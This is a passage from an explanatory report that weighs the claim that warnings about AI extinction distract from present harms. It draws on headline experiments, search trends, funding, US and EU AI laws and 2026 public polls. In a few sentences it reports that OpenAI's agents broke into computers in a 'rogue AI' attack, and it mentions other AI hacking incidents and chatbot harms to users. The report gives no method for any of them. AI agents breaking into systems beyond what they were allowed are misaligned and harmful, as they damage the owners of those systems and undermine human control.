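| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
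| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms, which participants still rated as more likely than existential ones. The only result that favours the distraction claim is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. But the June experiment included no Britons, so it can't rule out an effect only in Britain.

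Zvi Mowshowitz drew a stronger conclusion from the results in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, arguing that news of existential risk seems to make people clearly more concerned about present harms. The February result supports him. The June result points in the same direction but is too weak to add much support. Häggström mentions an earlier experiment, by Friedrich in 2023, in which people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on problems in AI ethics. Together, these experiments are good evidence that warnings of extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, but only suggestive evidence that they increase it.

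Participants answered soon after reading five headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of months of coverage. They also rated each danger separately, so they could report high concern about all of them. Ranking is a harder test because moving one danger up the list pushes another down. Participants did rank outcomes by impact in the first two experiments, but the published article concentrates on the separate ratings.

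Among present harms, participants worried most about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. All three experiments took place before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, so they provide little evidence about whether extinction warnings affect concern about suicide or delusions among chatbot users. Emma Hoes made a more cautious claim than the one in her article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

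Arvind Narayanan, who had called the pause letter a distraction in 2023, responded to the article by admitting that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument". He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished two versions of the argument, one about individuals' opinions and another about the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. The experiments test only the first, but Narayanan thought events had not supported the second either. In his view, the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

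Another reason to doubt that extinction warnings distract much from present harms is that they may not hold people's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and can't easily connect the end of humanity to their own lives. Concern rises more readily when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigning about extinction may waste an opportunity to engage the public, but it is less likely to draw attention away from people who suffer present harms.

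### What people search for and what the press covers

Häggström and Swoboda et al. both rely on an analysis, posted online in December 2023, of what happened after that spring's warnings. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the AI safety community than to its critics, compared Google searches before and after the surge of interest in extinction. He measured changes in standard deviations, which show how large a change is relative to normal variation. Searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, those for the AI Now Institute by 0.9 and those for "algorithmic bias" by 0.5. Searches for Emily Bender barely changed, and those for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

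These are totals, and ChatGPT could have raised all of them. The author therefore tried to estimate the effect of interest in extinction, controlling for general interest in AI. More interest in extinction was associated with somewhat more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. But for each standard deviation increase in interest in extinction, searches for "copyright" were 0.3 standard deviations lower and searches for "AI ethics" were 0.1 lower.

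As in the example of the invented newspapers, searches for "copyright" rose, by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, but the estimate implies that they would have risen further without the interest in extinction. This result deserves little weight, because most people who search for "copyright" are not thinking about AI, and the model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing driving both kinds of search. The author considered that assumption false and the evidence weak. The same doubt applies to the estimates that favour his conclusion.

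He also found that prominent people in AI ethics gained Twitter followers faster during and after the surge. Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each saw a sudden jump. All three were criticising the talk of extinction at the time, so some new followers may have followed them for that criticism rather than for their views on bias or surveillance. Still, the dispute about extinction gave them a larger audience, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that it silenced them.

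Searches and follower counts are poor substitutes for a count of news stories, and nobody seems to have published a comparable analysis for 2025 or 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor judged that his prediction of extinction got vastly more coverage than the summer's hacking incidents. They thought this was because newspapers report hacks every day and these ones did no known harm to ordinary people, whereas the prospect of everyone dying is visceral. Coxon's colleagues were also eager to talk to reporters as soon as there was news they could connect to their worries.

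Narayanan and Kapoor gave no count, but the contrast they describe fits the coverage. It is good evidence that editors prefer stories about extinction to stories about dangers with firmer support. It is weaker evidence of distraction, because the hacks came to light in July and had received their modest coverage before Coxon said anything, so his resignation can't have displaced it. The hacks are also not the sort of harm that the AI ethics community had accused others of neglecting. Many in the AI safety community had been frustrated all summer that the public took so little notice of the hacks.

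### Who gets the money

Groups that work on present harms don't appear to have lost their main funders after the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 Ford granted the group $1.33 million over three years, roughly four times as much per year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

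These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but little else. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so staff may have begun work on the August awards before the letters appeared. The figures also cover only a few well-known recipients, so they would not include a small group that failed to find a funder.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a different complaint in a September 2025 position paper. It objected that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, receive "outsized resources". This can be true even though the Ford Foundation increased its grants, because the complaint is about shares of funding rather than total amounts. But a large share for one cause shows distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to the other. There is little reason to think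 that the AI safety community's wealthiest donors would have paid for studies of biased mortgage software instead. Displacement is more likely at public research agencies and universities, where researchers in the two fields may apply for the same grants and posts.

*From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines research closer to engineering, by people who are already fixing unreliable systems, and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. Lawmakers may also lose interest in a subject that sounds like science fiction. The writer and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers to see how far research on AI safety fits the idea that its purpose is to prevent extinction. Their review is a useful description of the field, but it stops at 1 November 2023. Papers take so long to write and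 publish that the review can't show much about the effect of letters released that spring.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked at 81 papers on AI and existential risk and found that few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This supports the AI ethics community's complaint that people who study extinction neglect such questions. However, Bareis and colleagues selected only papers about existential risk, so their sample can't show whether other researchers stopped studying corporate power.

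### What companies and governments work on

In February 2024 Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called them "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies care about present harms when those harms damage their brands. That seems right, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. Low pay for the people who label training data rarely embarrasses a company in the same way, and neither does a biased model that a customer uses out of public view.

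The other example Swoboda and colleagues give is a 2024 complaint to the US financial regulator, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The researchers take this as a sign that the company wanted to suppress discussion of every harm, not to use one to distract from another. But a company could do both, with its chief executive warning in general terms about future systems while its lawyers stop staff from describing problems with current ones.

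OpenAI did work on present harms after its chief executive signed the Statement on AI Risk. In 2025, for example, it changed how ChatGPT handles suicidal users. Those changes came after Adam Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit, so they can't show what the company would have done earlier if it had thought less about extinction. To find out, a researcher would need to know how OpenAI divided its safety staff and computing power between the two kinds of harm, and how that changed over time.

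Governments are the hardest case, and critics have a reasonable reply to Hoes and Gilardi about them. People can worry about a new risk without worrying less about others, but ministers and parliamentary committees have time for only so many meetings and hearings. A survey of the public can't measure who gets that time. Blake Richards, who wrote the 2023 essay with Lajoie and Sridhar, said in an interview that politicians remember only a few points from any briefing. If they hear that AI may kill everyone, they will certainly remember it, and they may forget the warning about biased models in mortgage decisions.

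Richards described a believable mechanism but gave no example of a politician who forgot about present harms. Bareis and colleagues give some examples of politicians paying attention to extinction. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, the Commission chose Yoshua Bengio to chair one of the groups drafting its code of practice for general AI models. These examples establish the second step of the distraction claim, that extinction gained a place on the agenda. To establish the third step, Bareis and colleagues would have to show which issues were displaced.

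One of their examples even counts against them. They say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. But Andreessen dismisses that risk and opposes most rules on AI. If he has had influence in Washington, it has probably set back both people worried about extinction and people worried about discrimination.

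### Häggström's account of the quarrel

Häggström also tries to explain in his essay why two groups who both want AI to benefit society get on so badly. He begins with Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were roughly synonyms until he discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

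Häggström had expected to find both sides accusing each other of stealing attention, but he concluded that the demands for silence came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. People in AI safety rarely objected to work on bias or privacy, he wrote, but were annoyed at being told to stop talking about extinction. This is an informed impression based on his reading and conversations, and he says his heart is mostly on the AI safety side.

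Some people worried about extinction have since made the same accusation against AI ethics. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that it was "poisoning the well" for them. He thought the Trump administration had come to associate the word "safety" with campaigns against bias, and so would not listen when someone used it to mean survival. One of his readers pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky had also complained of smaller issues derailing the effort to keep AI from killing everyone. Mowshowitz offered no more evidence that one concern was displacing the other than most critics of the pause letter had.

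Häggström suggests some psychological reasons why people in AI ethics dismiss existential risk. Speakers who routinely open their talks with a joke about science fiction may come to believe the joke. People who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups may struggle with a danger that would kill both. He labels this as speculation, and it is the weakest part of the essay, since anyone can invent equally unflattering motives for the AI safety community, as many people have done. His criticism of his own side for appealing to generations thousands of years away is more useful. He argues that if AI could kill people who are alive now, bringing in their distant descendants is unnecessary and makes the danger sound less urgent.

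Häggström also thinks the AI ethics and AI safety communities are wrong to see each other as the opponent, and he would rather they united against the accelerationists. He counts Yann LeCun as an accelerationist, yet when LeCun debated against Bengio in June 2023, his partner was Melanie Mitchell, who is concerned with AI's present faults. Émile P. Torres instead groups the AI safety community with the accelerationists, because both ultimately want superintelligence.

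His main point is that the dispute over attention depends on whether the danger is real. Whittaker has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, time spent on it is wasted even if this leaves the victims of present harms no worse off. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), published eight months after Hoes and Gilardi's article, similarly calls the existential-risk thesis primarily "an ideological distraction", on the grounds that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement in AI or misalignment that was both lethal and intractable. Experiments on headlines can't refute that argument, because it is about what AI can do.

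Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger, above 10% within a decade, could accept every step of the distraction claim and still think that warnings of extinction were worth losing a few stories about biased software.

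## Have lawmakers put catastrophic risks ahead of everyday harms?

On 26 October 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published the charge that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills against AI's worst outcomes and neglect its common harms. Readers can check this version of the distraction claim against the laws. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, describes a similar complaint from sceptics, who fear that talk of doomsday will lead to rules that favour the technology giants over smaller competitors.

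The same legislatures have usually passed laws on both catastrophic risks and everyday harms, and they have usually dealt with everyday harms first. This mostly contradicts the claim that lawmakers have neglected everyday harms. The claim about industry backing is more accurate, but it applies to both kinds of law.

| | Against catastrophic risk | Against present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Three laws on deceptive AI content in elections |
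| California, 2025 | SB 53 (September): published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | SB 243 (October): suicide protocol and disclosures for companion chatbots |
| California, 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405: standards for AI auditors; AB 1864: checks on buyers of synthetic genes | SB 1119: age checks, time limits and parental controls for companion chatbots; SB 947: no firing by AI alone |
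| New York | RAISE Act (December 2025): safety plans and incident reports | Companion chatbot law (May 2025): suicide protocol and reminders that the chatbot is not human |
| Illinois | SB 315 (July 2026): annual independent audits | Ban on therapy by AI (August 2025) |
| European Union | Duties on the most capable models (from August 2025): risk assessments and incident reports | Ban on AI-made intimate images (from December 2026) |
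| US federal law | None as of September 2026 | TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025): removal of intimate images within 48 hours |
| Bills in Congress, 2026 | Frontier Act, AI Kill Switch Act | GUARD Act: no AI companions for minors |

SB 813 and AB 1405 only partly fit in the left-hand column. They set standards for auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, which includes rules on chatbots and children as well as on frontier models.

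### Which came first

New York and Illinois acted on present harms before catastrophic risk. Congress has also acted on present harms but has yet to pass a law on catastrophic risk. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, two weeks before SB 243, on present harms. But Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) notes that he had already signed three laws against deceptive political content in 2024. He vetoed SB 1047, a much broader bill on frontier models, that same year.

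SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, would have required developers of very large models to keep a way to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. Several members of Congress wrote to oppose it, partly on the grounds that it addressed hypothetical dangers and ignored demonstrable ones such as discrimination and workplace displacement. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, called this argument "bad-faith whataboutism" in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

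The magazine concludes that the argument worked, but that is hard to establish because technology companies were also lobbying against the bill and Newsom gave a different reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He then appointed a working group, whose report informed the narrower SB 53.

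Individual politicians have also worked on both problems. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In September 2026 both hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill about nuclear and biological threats, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, wrote the GUARD Act and a bill that would make developers give the Energy Department details of their most capable models before release. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, supports both bills. This overlap is evidence against the idea of two rival camps in Congress, though work on one subject could still delay the other.

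### Who supported the laws

Companies backed several of the laws on catastrophic risk. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both auditing laws and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the auditing bills because it feared California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

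Companies also backed laws on harms to users. OpenAI and Pinterest endorsed SB 1119 on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Legislators had named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. We therefore can't tell from a company's support which kind of harm a bill addresses, though we may learn more from it about how much the bill would cost that company.

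Industry groups fought harder against broad restrictions, but Newsom signed two bills they opposed. AB 1709 bars certain platforms from offering autoplay and recommended feeds to users under 16. The state's labour federation sponsored SB 947, the law against firing by AI alone, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to it.

He had been less willing to do so in 2025. On the day he signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He feared the bill could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. In two successive years he vetoed the stricter bill, first on catastrophic risk and then on harm to children, and ended up signing a milder one on the same subject. Pressure from companies may well have contributed to both vetoes. If so, the companies weakened protection against both kinds of harm,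 which is a different problem from lawmakers preferring one to the other.

The 2026 vetoes give the charge slightly more support. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale, describes three AI and privacy bills that Newsom vetoed. One would have regulated AI in psychotherapy, and another would have banned companies from selling or sharing sensitive personal information. Newsom agreed with the bills' intent but thought them too broad or difficult to carry out. He had raised similar objections to AB 1064, so caution about broad rules explains these vetoes at least as well as a preference for laws about catastrophe.

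### Why the laws take different forms

A companion chatbot has many users, and some of them come to harm every year. Legislators can therefore look at what went wrong and write detailed rules. Under SB 1119, operators must find out which users are children or else treat everyone as a child. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists the default settings for children:

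- no more than one hour of continuous use and two hours a day;
- no push notifications;
- no memory that persists between conversations, with some exceptions from the age of 16.

Only a parent can change these settings. Operators also need a plan for responding when a child talks about suicide. An inspector or a parent with a phone can check whether the time limit works.

Legislators can't write a comparable rule for a catastrophe that has never happened, because they don't know which setting would prevent it and developers know far more about their models than the state does. SB 53 therefore mainly requires companies to disclose information. Developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which the statute defines as risks of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical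 safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

A right to sue is also less useful against catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year, or 1% of the damage. That gives it far too little reason to be careful. If a disaster killed most people, there might be no court left to hear the case. A chatbot company that contributes to one death, however, can usually pay the family, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent more deaths.

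These differences explain part of the contrast, and so does politics. SB 1047 shows that a legislature can demand a shutdown switch and outside audits for dangers that have not materialised, and Illinois now requires yearly audits. SB 1119 combines both approaches by requiring risk assessments before release and independent child-safety audits, and allowing lawsuits afterwards.

Some writers would organise the rules differently. In Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a legal scholar argues that lawmakers should start from the interests AI can threaten, such as privacy, equality and safety, and build duties around them. Under that approach, the break-in at Hugging Face and the death of Megan Garcia's son would both be questions of safety. The think tank FREOPP, in *AI regulation is coming to your state*, instead prefers narrow national rules such as the TAKE IT DOWN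 Act to laws that regulate AI as a category. Narrow rules suit images that a platform can find and delete, but they would be much harder to apply to an accident nobody can describe in advance.

### Which laws are easier to enforce

California's laws on user harms have stronger enforcement than SB 53 because victims can sue without waiting for an official to take up their case. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is a small sum for a frontier company. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under SB 1119, a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue. WilmerHale's lawyers found no other right to sue among the 2026 bills they reviewed, and the rest leave enforcement to state officials.

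Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes an even larger penalty, of up to $1 million per child, for social media companies that negligently harm children. That law, AB 2, applies to a chatbot company only if it also runs a social media platform.

The European Union's AI Act also sets its highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, for prohibited practices, compared with a maximum of 3% for developers of general-purpose models. Besides giving platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publishing them a crime punishable by prison. The comparison is less clear in New York, where a company that breaks the RAISE Act can be fined $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, while the penalty under the state's companion chatbot law is up to $15,000 a day. At the maximum rate, the chatbot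 penalty would reach $3 million after 200 days.

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. The attack was the kind of event the law's supporters feared. The law probably did not apply because it treats loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The agents broke into computers but are not known to have hurt anyone.

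People who worry about catastrophe find SB 53 weak for other reasons too. In The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), a student who had interviewed safety researchers complained that companies get fifteen days to report an incident, and that no public body can then do anything about it. The student wanted the government to be able to shut down a dangerous system at once. Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, adds in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, with each company choosing the test and deciding what counts as harmful. Belli's main subject is harm from chatbots, yet he and the student have much the same complaint about SB 53.

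California's new auditing laws may eventually help, but AB 1405 gives the state until 1 January 2029 to set up its register of auditors. Governor Newsom's office called the laws the first of their kind in the country, although the law firm WilmerHale says Connecticut and Virginia created state-recognised frameworks for AI audits before California did.

### What a count of laws leaves out

Far more bills address present harms than catastrophic risks. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) cites a count of 1,136 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 136 became law and only 26 directly regulated AI companies. In 2026, state legislatures passed more than two dozen child-safety bills on social media and AI before California's September batch.

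But one law can matter much more than another. The Cato Institute's *States remain AI regulatory leader* mentions an Oregon law that stops an AI agent from using the title of registered nurse, and a North Dakota law against stalking people with a robot. A count of laws gives each of these the same weight as SB 53. If every legislature copied North Dakota's law, laws on present harms would outnumber those on catastrophic risks by even more, but most victims of AI would be no better off.

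No one can count the bills that legislators never wrote because they were busy with frontier models. A researcher looking for signs of them would need drafting requests, committee calendars and interviews with staff. Such evidence could still support the narrower charge that attention to catastrophic risks has delayed particular laws on everyday harms, even though legislatures passed others.

Existing law also makes it harder to judge lawmakers' priorities by counting new laws. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why politicians should panic when they could use the laws they already have. That approach works better for present harms. The attorneys general are suing OpenAI, and laws against discrimination and fraud apply whether or not the offender used AI. A legislature may have passed few new laws on those subjects because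 it passed the relevant ones decades ago. There was much less existing law on how to train and contain a frontier model.

The new laws still leave some people out. Only children and those acting for them can sue under SB 1119, so it would not have helped the parents of Bowen Wan, who was 31 when she died. They have to rely on general law. Workers gained some protection on 30 September, when Newsom signed laws that limit workplace surveillance and require employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. Laws signed that day also require developers of medical decision tools to take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). But his summary of the new laws includes nothing about the pay of people who label training data or filter toxic text, a concern that critics of the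 pause letter had stressed in 2023. The charge that lawmakers have neglected everyday harms is more convincing for these workers than for children who use chatbots.

### What the September warnings achieved in Washington

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace got politicians' attention, and dozens of members of Congress promoted proposals to regulate AI models. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several, but two of the most developed, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, date from July. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their advanced systems. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg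 Casar planned a permanent ban on superintelligence, and two House members wanted federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported that it would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harm.

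None of this was likely to become law quickly. The House had one week left before its break for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Politicians talked more about extinction that month than in any other, but according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on AI's effect on electricity bills.

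President Trump responded without Congress. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Fifteen days later he and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as a way for companies to "self-police", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

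The external auditors are close to what the pause letter's signatories asked for, but the accord leaves the companies in charge. Trump had also preferred a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. TVW reports that developers let US intelligence agencies examine frontier models first, but that no requirement covers the whole industry.

It is difficult to say how much warnings of extinction contributed to the accord. The summer's break-ins had given the White House a reason to act whatever it thought of Coxon's predictions, and the president, who considers the danger a hoax, may have signed mainly to ease pressure for a law. Three weeks is also too short to expect legislation. Cruz and Klobuchar first introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024, and Trump signed it eleven months later.

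People who warn of extinction have fared no better over the longer term. In October 2023, five months after the Statement on AI Risk, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. His order also addressed discrimination and privacy. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and four months later he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Under that law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a website that ignores a valid request to remove an intimate image. There is no legal penalty for companies that ignore the accord.

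## What do the public and AI researchers say they worry about?

Most Americans say they worry about AI when pollsters ask, but only about one in a hundred names AI or any other technology as the country's most important problem. This may help explain why Congress passed nothing in September 2026 despite talking so much about extinction. AI researchers' views are less clear, because most researchers don't answer surveys and those who do disagree.

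### Fear of extinction

In May 2023, soon after the pause letter, Ipsos polled 4,415 American adults for Reuters, and 61% said AI could threaten civilisation. The best evidence of change since then is in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. President Trump's dismissal of the danger may have made the issue partisan, though these figures can't show that.

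The Future of Life Institute (2025) polled 2,000 American adults around the time it released its superintelligence statement. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. Respondents ranked technology companies fourth among those who should decide how AI develops, behind international scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientists. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in these answers, but pollsters with no such campaign have also found strong support for regulation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of Americans wanted strict regulation that August and 25% preferred minimal regulation.

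Pollsters asked the public about AI again within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) summarised a poll that Politico commissioned from the research firm Public First, and CBS News published its own in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC came in October, and the Los Angeles Times reported it in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

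| Pollster | Date (2026) | Sample | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | AI acting on its own to harm people | Most people worried |
| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September | Adults nationwide | Future AI systems threatening human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
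| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In total, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk, including 61% of 2024 Trump voters and 72% of Kamala Harris voters. That gap is smaller than the one YouGov found between conservatives and liberals. But one person might use "moderate" for a 1% chance and another for a 30% chance, so the figures don't show how many respondents share Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade.

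More people also worry about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33% in a Quinnipiac poll. CBS News also found more concern about humans. The more common fear is therefore closer to the "rogue human" that Seth Lazar and his colleagues described in 2023 than to the escaped superintelligence that many signatories have in mind.

It is hard to tell how much of this worry the September warnings created. Half of Americans already said they were worried about AI in August, according to Rutgers University, and 30% said they were angry about it, up from 19% in late 2024. On 30 September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in March. The warnings may have increased fear of extinction without changing what people expect from the AI they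 use.

In Politico's poll, about half of respondents thought AI executives sincerely believed that AI could destroy humanity, and 26% thought the executives' warnings were marketing, according to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. Even so, 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac University's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

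### How wording changes the answer

Support for halting AI development depends heavily on what else people can choose.

| Poll | Choice offered | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce the risks, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
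| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% |

The last two polls are the fairest comparison, because they came out within two weeks of each other. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose to slow development down. Politico's respondents did not have that option, so anyone who wanted to slow down had to pick a pause, pick carrying on, or say they didn't know, and some evidently picked the pause. A campaigner can therefore cite Politico's poll to say that nearly half of Americans want a pause, and an opponent can cite Quinnipiac's to say that fewer than a third want to stop.

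The institute's figure is a year older, so it differs in timing as well as wording. But people tend to agree with a proposal when they aren't shown an alternative, and "until safety is proven" makes opposition sound like support for unsafe AI. CBS News concluded that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it, which fits all these results better than the claim that most Americans want a moratorium.

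The gap is even bigger for jobs. In a Gallup (2026) survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. The two views are consistent, since AI could eliminate millions of jobs without eliminating most people's.

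Other polls also suggest that people expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Balara (2026) reported that in an April 2026 Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI mostly hurts job creation in the United States, while 21% said it mostly helps. When asked about their own personal lives, only 30% said it mostly hurts and 26% said it mostly helps.

### Jobs, fraud, children and human contact

No pollster seems to have asked people to rank extinction, job loss, fraud, harm to children and loss of human contact. Readers have to compare answers to separate questions, so small differences mean little.

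The public worries about job loss and losing control of AI about equally. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Many respondents had both concerns, including Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who told the pollsters' reporters that he worried mainly about losing work to self-driving trucks but also brought up *The Terminator*.

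Worry about jobs has grown fastest among people early and late in their careers. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share among those aged 45 to 59 rose from 75% to 84%. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about employment. Young adults also worried more than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, so experience with the technology doesn't seem to calm them. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, close to the figure for everyone.

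In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents most feared humans using AI to do harm, but that includes both fraud and making a bioweapon, so the poll doesn't show how many had fraud in mind. The closest figure may be from the Fox News poll, where 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps. Voters were more negative about AI's effect on privacy than on any other subject in that poll, including jobs.

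In April 2025, before most of the lawsuits, Americans had conflicting views about AI and the job market but were "in sync" in their concern about the youngest generation, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

People worry about AI reducing human contact about as much as they worry about it causing unemployment. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 57% were extremely or very concerned about AI leading to less connection between people, and 56% were as concerned about job loss. People evidently worry about more than the most spectacular danger, which fits the headline experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi.

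### Concern and salience

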